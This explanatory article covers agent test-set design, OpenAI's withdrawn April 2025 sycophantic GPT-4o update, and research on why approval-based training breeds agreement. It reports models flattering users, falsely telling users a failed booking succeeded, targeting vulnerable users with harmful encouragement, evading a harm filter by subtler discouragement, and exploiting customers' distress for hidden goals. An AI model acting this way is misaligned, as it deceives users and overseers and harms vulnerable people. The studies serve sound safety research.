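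The Rasch model assumes that an agent that does well on one kind of question will do well on the others. But an analytics agent might be good at finding the right table and bad at statistics. The more accurate adaptive method in Meta's study allows for several abilities and estimates how strongly each question depends on each one. Questions can also differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that these differences matter most when a question's difficulty is close to the agent's ability.

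### How reused verdicts hide a regression

Suppose 40 of Meta's 519 questions involve converting currencies, and the agent has passed all of them for a week, so the team caches these results. A developer then changes a tool and breaks currency conversion. The score on the full benchmark would drop by 7.7 points, but the cached score wouldn't change because the agent wouldn't rerun those questions.

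Caching saves time by skipping the questions that the agent reliably gets right, but those are the questions where a regression would appear. A cached question produces no new results, so if every run used the cache, nobody would see a regression until the old results expired. She and Lin required at least five results from the previous seven days, which limits how long this could last.

Reusing old verdicts also caused errors when no particular fault had appeared. At the loosest setting, a question that the agent had passed in 70% of recent runs counted as a certain pass. At the strictest setting, caching reused a verdict only if every result in the past week had been the same. This meant running 82% of the questions, and the average error was 0.81 points, or about four questions. Running a random 77% of the questions gave a smaller average error, 0.69 points. So some results had changed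 even among the roughly 95 questions that looked completely stable.

Adaptive testing has a milder form of the same weakness. It tends to skip questions that are very easy for the agent, because they are likely to add little information, and fills in their results with predictions. If the currency questions were all easy, it would probably skip most of them, and the model would predict that the agent had passed them. Its good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. She and Lin didn't measure how often any method missed a regression, and they list this as a limitation.

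### Why Meta chose fixed subsets

Although adaptive testing was more accurate, Meta deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, mainly for simplicity, and let developers choose the size. Meta's system runs many questions at once, while adaptive testing has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. If each question took a minute, 200 in a row would take three hours and 20 minutes, longer than the full benchmark takes now.

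Fixed subsets also make failures easier to investigate. Every version of the agent answers the same questions, so a developer can see which ones changed from pass to fail. In an adaptive test, two versions may answer different questions. A fixed subset also includes a proportionate share of easy questions, which should help it catch regressions. In the currency example, a representative subset of 200 would contain about 15 of the 40 questions, though this isn't guaranteed because the subset is balanced by difficulty, not subject.

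She and Lin also tested the same subsets, without adjusting them, on 299 runs of five other kinds of agent. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for a random sample. The subsets could also be built from few past runs. Using only the 14 runs from the last day of the design period gave an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as the 1.40 from all 287 runs.

This stability may be partly because the agent didn't change much during the study. A switch to a new model could change which questions are hard. She and Lin recommend re-estimating the difficulties after any major change and regularly running all 519 questions to check the subset's error. The full runs are also needed because a team that keeps tuning its agent on the same 200 questions may improve only on those. Even the full benchmark may be too small to detect a slight drop in quality.

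### What each test set gives up

| | Trace2Eval | Meta's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real requests, but only those that could be rebuilt and were hard enough | Questions that analysts thought worth asking |
| Privacy | Needs users' consent and the removal of personal details | Uses no user data |
| Cost | Each task has to be rebuilt and checked, and each result graded three times | Analysts write the questions once, then each full run takes three hours |
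| Comparability over time | Each new batch of tasks is a different test | The same questions can be used for months |
| Renewal | Repeat the process on recent sessions | Analysts write new questions |

Trace2Eval is also limited in its realism because each test gives the agent a single request summarising what the user wanted, while real users often reveal this over several messages. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in JetBrains coding software. About half had only one user message, and a third had at least three. In these longer sessions, people moved between asking for changes, asking how the code worked, planning and reviewing. About 45% of their messages concerned bug fixes or new features, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

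To test whether this matters, Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each. Agents' costs roughly doubled, but their success rates didn't change consistently. Single-request tests might therefore underestimate cost more than they distort success rates. However, the messages were written in advance, so they couldn't be adapted to the agent's mistakes as a real user's would be.

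The realism of Meta's questions is harder to judge. Analysts know the company's data and may write very good questions, but She and Lin don't compare them with what users ask. A team could make that comparison by labelling a random sample of live requests and measuring the total variation between the sample and the test set, as Shi and colleagues did, without putting any user's request in the test set.

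### When to renew a test set

A test set can become outdated even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the shop's traffic changes between spring and autumn:

| Type of request | Agent's pass rate | Share in spring | Share in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| Deliveries | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Product advice | 60% | 20% | 35% |

The total variation between the two seasons is 15%. In autumn, the agent would still score 84% on a test set built in spring, but its pass rate with real customers would have fallen to 79.5%. The shop can correct this by weighting its existing test cases to match the new traffic. If customers start making a new kind of request, such as sending photos of damaged goods, weighting won't help and the shop will need new test cases.

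Teams also have to use their own traffic for this, because a test set that represents one product's users may not suit another's. Slinko and colleagues compared the longer JetBrains sessions with those in three public collections and found a different mix of requests in each.

Better agents can also make a test set outdated. In the Rasch model, a question of difficulty 0 has an information value of 0.25 for an agent of ability 0, but only 0.045 for an agent of ability 3, which passes it 95% of the time. The question can still catch regressions, but it no longer helps much to compare good agents. Trace2Eval may be close to this point, since its best agent scored 92.4 out of 100 on the first attempt.

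Trace2Eval's process could keep supplying new tasks, but Shi and colleagues have published only one batch, so nobody has yet shown that a second would measure the same thing. As with any new version of a dataset, the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the shop has to run its old agent on them before comparing that agent with a new agent.

Both agents can be run on both sets only while the old agent still works, and a company that rents its model from a provider may lose access when the provider retires it. It is therefore safest to run them when the new set is introduced. The shop can then use the autumn tasks to estimate current performance and keep the spring tasks to check that the agent hasn't got worse at them.

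## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Keeping a test set current doesn't help with a fault that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version did well in the company's tests, and the users who tried it before the full release liked it. But it was also sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them instead of using good judgment. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

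OpenAI published a short explanation of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller account of the training and testing, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the *New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

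### How OpenAI trained and released it

To make an update, OpenAI first trains a base model on example answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model.

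The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless alone. A user asks whether to put her savings into a café. The primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the reward, the candid reply still wins:

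candid = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Suppose a second change, also harmless by itself, moves another 20% of the reward to scores that favour flattery just as much. With both changes in place, the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By the weekend users were complaining about excessive praise, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it started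 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because that would have lost the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

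### What each check measured

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and their results were mostly good. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

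The safety evaluations that could block a release tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking dangerous instructions. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. These tests largely did not cover cases where the model gave an ordinary user too much encouragement for a bad plan.

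The A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back each day. But flattery can improve all of these measures. Fortune (2025) describes a reporter who enjoyed ChatGPT's praise for an outline, then began to wonder whether it would ever call an idea second-rate. If the reporter had clicked thumbs-up while enjoying the praise, the rating wouldn't have reflected these later doubts.

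Expert testers, who were experienced model designers, talked to each new version to see how it behaved, and they came closest to finding the problem. Some told OpenAI that this version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees interviewed by the *Times* remember a more specific warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

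OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts because users in the A/B test had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users' response in the A/B test deserved less weight than it got, because user approval had also been part of the reward during training. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in an A/B test, whether it has become more useful or just more flattering. The test could therefore show that training had raised approval, but not that doing so was a good idea. Only the expert testers assessed the model's manner without relying on how much users liked it.

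The popular public leaderboard LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, would have had the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B tests, because both measured which answers people preferred. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report on an earlier stage of GPT-4o's development. According to the report, versions trained heavily on user preferences hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena.

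Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If all of them switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. The drop could be even smaller, because some of them might like the replies that were harming them.

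The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

### What is known about the cause

OpenAI confirmed that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that no release test measured sycophancy, and that the company launched the update despite testers' concerns. It was less certain why the model changed. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that each change in the update may have contributed to the shift and that user feedback had probably amplified it. It had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

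The *Times* gives a more definite cause: staff who examined the update found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. It could train the same update with and without the signal, then measure sycophancy on the same prompts. To find out whether the changes had combined, as in the café example, it would need more versions, up to eight for the three changes it named. Its original tests of each change wouldn't have answered the question unless they measured sycophancy.

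GPT-4o was learning from users' preferences even before April 2025. The *Journal* reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Engineers kept relying on this data in later updates, although some staff had warned that using it too heavily could make the model unsafe. The thumbs signal therefore added to a process that already rewarded approval, which may help explain why the March version was also sycophantic.

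### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its second post, OpenAI promised these changes:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- give more weight to expert testers' warnings
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase and comment on it before launch
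- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI later introduced a sycophancy test and a new training method, which it describes in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. In training, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On the test, a fixed set of messages likely to provoke bad replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave free users sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often.

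The drop in sycophancy in live traffic is better evidence than the offline score alone, and it comes from an A/B test that measured the behaviour instead of users' approval. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy, and a model trained against it could learn to avoid the obvious compliments that the grader detects while still agreeing with a bad plan. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't state whether the same grader produced the training rewards and the test results, or how often it agreed with human reviewers. The baseline is the most recent GPT-4o, so the figures don't compare GPT-5 with the update that OpenAI withdrew.

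OpenAI added emotional reliance to its testing in October 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation set for it. It still had to decide what to do when test results conflicted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update released that August, has no separate section on sycophancy, but it reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about sensitive subjects. The table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

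| Subject | Previous ChatGPT model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the drop for self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that undesirable replies hadn't become more common in live experiments. It said it would investigate why the results differed.

This resembles the choice of April 2025, but the live evidence was more relevant this time because OpenAI was counting bad replies. It may still have missed rare ones. OpenAI had explained in its GPT-5.1 system card that live measurements indicate how common a problem is, while its offline tests focus on conversations closer to the worst case. A model can get worse in those conversations without changing the overall rate much.

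It is harder to tell whether personality problems can now block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, but OpenAI introduced them in response to a different problem, its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Test scores also can't show whether an expert's objection would now outweigh a good A/B result, or whether OpenAI went ahead with the alpha tests.

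Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 *Journal* report, describes two outside studies that found improvement. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less prone to endorsing possible delusions or making users overly dependent on it.

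Users still disagree about how sycophantic ChatGPT is. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist suggested to ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier and in another that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT partly agreed with the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second, qualifying both answers. One informal test isn't enough to tell whether this was mild sycophancy or whether the second claim has better evidence behind it.

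### The argument over user feedback

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the detail in OpenAI's second post and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Others blamed the company's aims. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement".

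The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone asking about her own plan for a café would like to hear that it is good, while a reviewer with no stake in it can more easily prefer a warning. If so, professional reviewers should be a useful check on users' ratings, though they may know less about what the user needs.

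OpenAI's first post on the April update promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later in 2025, the company wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem by itself. The withdrawn model also increased daily return visits, which may mean that people found it useful or that they had grown attached to it.

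OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to please users. GPT-5 was less agreeable when it came out in August 2025, and so many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By December Altman was asking for "better use of user signals" and naming first place on LM Arena as a goal. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful and that it balanced feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't judge how much had changed.

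OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, officially because fewer people were using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* also cites a *Journal* report that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Some users saw the same warmth as a benefit, including a man who credited GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, so a company that ignored what users liked could remove something valuable to them.

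There are good reasons to keep collecting feedback. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Over a single weekend, users' complaints exposed and described a fault in the April update that the average rating in the A/B test had hidden.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe a safer way to use such reports. The company collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and gives the same prompts to newer models. For GPT-5.6, a grading model with web access checks the new answers, so pleasing the user doesn't earn a better score. On this set, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measures whether the model repeats the error the user reported. Because the set consists of past failures, it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT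 is wrong in ordinary use. A similar set for sycophancy would be harder to build, since people who enjoy being agreed with are unlikely to report it.

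## Why training on approval produces agreement: a theorem and two experiments

Researchers outside OpenAI have studied how training on approval affects a model, using mathematics, public preference data and small models they trained themselves.

### How reward and penalty set the result

Training on a reward usually has a second aim, which is to keep the model close to the one it started from. Otherwise the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

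average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's replies, of ln(new probability / old probability). The number β sets the price of moving away, so a small β allows strong optimisation. If training could set the probability of every reply freely, the best choice would be

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

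where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the model has only two possible replies, one that agrees with her and one that corrects her. Each starts at 50%. Approval has a weight of w in the reward and goes entirely to the agreeable reply, while accuracy has a weight of 1 − w and goes entirely to the corrective one. With β at 0.1, training would give these results:

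| w | Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Agreeable replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 88% |

Moving a fifth of the reward from accuracy to approval raises the probability of the agreeable reply from 12% to 88%. With β at 1, the same change would raise it only from 45% to 55%.

Training stops at 88% agreement because agreeing more often would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward. After the penalty, the 88% mix scores 0.543, compared with 0.531 for always agreeing and 0.500 for leaving the model unchanged.

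### When optimisation increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the β used here.) It counts a reply as sycophantic if the reply agrees with a false belief the user has expressed.

The proof is short. The formula multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward / β), then divides by Z. For one prompt, let p be the starting share of agreeing replies, M₁ the average multiplier among them, and M₀ the average multiplier among the correcting replies. The new share of agreeing replies is

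p × M₁ / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

The bottom line is Z. Subtracting p gives

change = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

As long as the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, every factor here except M₁ − M₀ must be positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. In the example with w at 0.6, M₁ is e⁶, or about 403, and M₀ is e⁴, or about 55, which gives the rise of 38 percentage points.

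The factor p × (1 − p) keeps the change small when the model already strongly favors one answer. If the agreeable reply's probability had started at 1% instead of 50%, the same rewards would have raised it only to about 7%.

The multipliers depend on the reward, which usually comes from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the common Bradley–Terry reward model, the odds of choosing one reply over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. If this holds for the raters, agreeing replies have a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. Shapira and colleagues prove that this higher average is enough to increase sycophancy when optimisation is weak.

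When optimisation is strong, comparing average rewards can wrongly predict that training will reduce sycophancy. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, while the rest are absurd flattery and win only 1%. Suppose also that all corrections have the same reward. Agreeing replies then have a slightly lower average reward than corrections, because their average log-odds of winning are negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09). Under very weak optimisation (β = 20), agreement would fall very slightly from 50%. But it would rise to 57% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1, because training can drop the absurd replies and keep the others.

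### How often reward models favour agreement

To test this in practice, Shapira and colleagues turned factual questions into prompts in which a user either guesses the answer or objects to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they sampled 64 replies with the model instructed to agree and 64 with it instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward.

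These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from.

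The 30–40% figure is less certain than the pattern. Telling a model to agree may also make its replies warmer or longer, and the researchers didn't control for this. Some prompts didn't contain a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so companies' own models may favour agreement more or less often.

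### The proposed penalty and its cost

The remedy in the paper is a constraint: on prompts with a false belief, the trained model may not agree more often than the starting model did. Of all the models that meet this constraint, Shapira and colleagues look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that training finds it if the reward for every agreeing reply is reduced by

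penalty = β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

or by nothing if M₁ is no larger than M₀. In the example with w at 0.6, the penalty is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. Both replies then earn 0.4, and the agreeable one stays at 50%. Because every agreeing reply loses the same amount, training can still favour the clearer or more useful ones among them.

The constraint doesn't remove agreement already present in the starting model. If that model agrees with half of users' mistakes, the corrected one may do the same. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the researchers propose a single penalty for all false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement may still rise on some prompts.

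The larger problem is that training needs a detector that can identify both false beliefs and agreement with them. Agreement can be subtle, for example when a reply mentions only the evidence on the user's side. Suppose the model starts with 25% open agreement, 25% subtle agreement and 50% correction, and the detector catches only the open kind. With the rewards above and a penalty of 0.2, training would cut open agreement to 10% but raise subtle agreement to 71%. Detected agreement would fall, even though total agreement would rise from 50% to 81%.

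Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward in best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest possible correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty does.

### Tracing agreement through data, rubrics and user profiles

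The theorem assumes that the reward may favour agreement but doesn't establish where that preference comes from in practice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three possible sources: people's choices between replies, the rubrics of LLM judges, and information about the user in the model's input. It tested each separately, so the results don't follow a single model from training data to personalised replies.

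They measured inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Agreeing with a true claim doesn't count. An LLM judge classified each reply using a label for whether the claim was valid, and it matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 replies.

The first study covered three public datasets of human choices between replies. HH-RLHF comes from paid workers imagining themselves as users, Chatbot Arena from real users, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table compares how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were.

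| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was reasonable, since it also appeared when the user was right. The important cases for training are those where the user was wrong, and the collections differed on them. On invalid claims about morals or other people, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How a company collects preferences may therefore affect whether its reward model favours flattery.

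These results weaken the claim that people simply prefer to hear that they are right. They don't show that the data is harmless, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on it. A reward model might learn to favour agreement from many examples with valid claims, then favour agreement with invalid claims too. Strong optimisation can also turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

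### When a rubric for kindness rewards agreement

The second study did train models, but on an LLM judge's scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

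For each value, one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, was trained to follow the rubric and another to follow a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The first group had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap between the groups grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

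The steady growth fits the theorem, since more training moves the model further towards whatever the reward favours. The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers had picked values whose rubrics were likely to reward agreement. When they tried 20 random values, some increased agreement and others reduced it. A team can't assume that a rubric for kindness will cause sycophancy, but it can check whether its judge scores a kind reply that endorses a mistake above a blunt one that corrects it.

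### Agreement with a user the model knows about

Personalisation can change a model's replies without any further training. In the third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with an invented user. They then added a one-paragraph profile of that user, a long conversation of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or both.

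| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, though the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so adding a profile wasn't enough by itself to produce the increase.

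The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the invented users had clearer views than most real people reveal and the messages concerned those views. A 2026 study of real conversations by Jain and colleagues, summarised by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also found that agreement often increased when a model received more context or a stored profile.

A test set containing only users' questions would miss this effect. If the online shop's agent sees a customer's history in production, its test cases should include a history too. The shop could run each case with and without the history and check whether the agent accepts a customer's mistaken reading of the returns policy more often with it.

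### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Information about a user can also reveal whether she is likely to reward agreement. About half a year before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to exploit this information during training, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that other language models simulated. After each round, the updated model talked to the simulated users again and received new ratings. The training method, a form of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can use ratings of single replies and doesn't need pairs. There were four kinds of conversation:

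- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use.
- In bookings, a tool failed without the user seeing the error.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political discussions, users revealed their views in their questions.

The model behaved well almost all the time at first, but it began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because mentioning the error tended to get a thumbs-down. Training on thumbs-up clicks like the grinder customer's carries the same risk.

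At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. For the therapy-like talks, Williams and colleagues then limited this to users whose background text suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

The reward-and-penalty formula helps to explain why such a small group was enough. It sets the probabilities separately for each prompt, including any information the prompt gives about the user, so the group's size doesn't appear in the formula. In the two-reply example, suppose 98% of users have w = 0.4 and 2% have w = 0.6. The model would agree with the first group 12% of the time and with the second 88% of the time. Across all users, it would agree 13.4% of the time, compared with 11.9% if nobody rewarded agreement more than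 accuracy. The average would hardly reveal how often the model agreed with the 2%. In practice, the group's size still matters, because the model has to see enough of these users to learn to recognise them.

### Why the safeguards and tests failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

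Next, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it classified as harmful from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the trained model from claiming false success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter left this subtler way of avoiding a thumbs-down, and a detector that catches only open agreement could do the same.

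Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples sometimes improved the scores, but the model was still unsafe for the users it had learned to target. A test could detect this behaviour only if it included users like them.

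An LLM judge did better when it examined conversations like those used in training. It recognised open encouragement of harm in the therapy-like and political conversations, but was less reliable on the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice conversations. Only the company that trains a model is likely to have such conversations to check.

### What simulated users cannot show

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. Their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or whether real people reveal their vulnerability so clearly. They acknowledge that their advice conversations were unrealistic, because users who took a harmful action had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. Real users may regret following bad advice and change how they rate it, which conversations of one or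 two turns can't capture.

The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't peculiar to one model. They didn't run the experiment with real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were paid evaluators rather than users seeking help.

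Later work shows that newer models can also target vulnerable people, though for a different reason. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen models promoted the goal, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for it. For nine openly available models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no problem. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

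The study shows that most of these models could use a customer's disclosure against her when given a reason to. Here the reason was an instruction, so the study doesn't show that user feedback had taught them to exploit people. Models fine-tuned to detect such replies were right 79% of the time, while general LLM judges averaged at most 62%. A company that relies on an ordinary judge for monitoring could therefore miss much of this behaviour.

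In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Jiang and colleagues report that how often a model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. The study had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered questions about public policy, finance and health.

### Whether these studies measure sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize much sycophancy research for leaving out human perception. They found five common ways to measure sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" or giving it a description of the user, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the replies. A model might change its answer because it is easily confused or because it is adapting reasonably to the user. Batzner and colleagues recommend terms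 such as "agreeableness bias" for results that don't include human perceptions.

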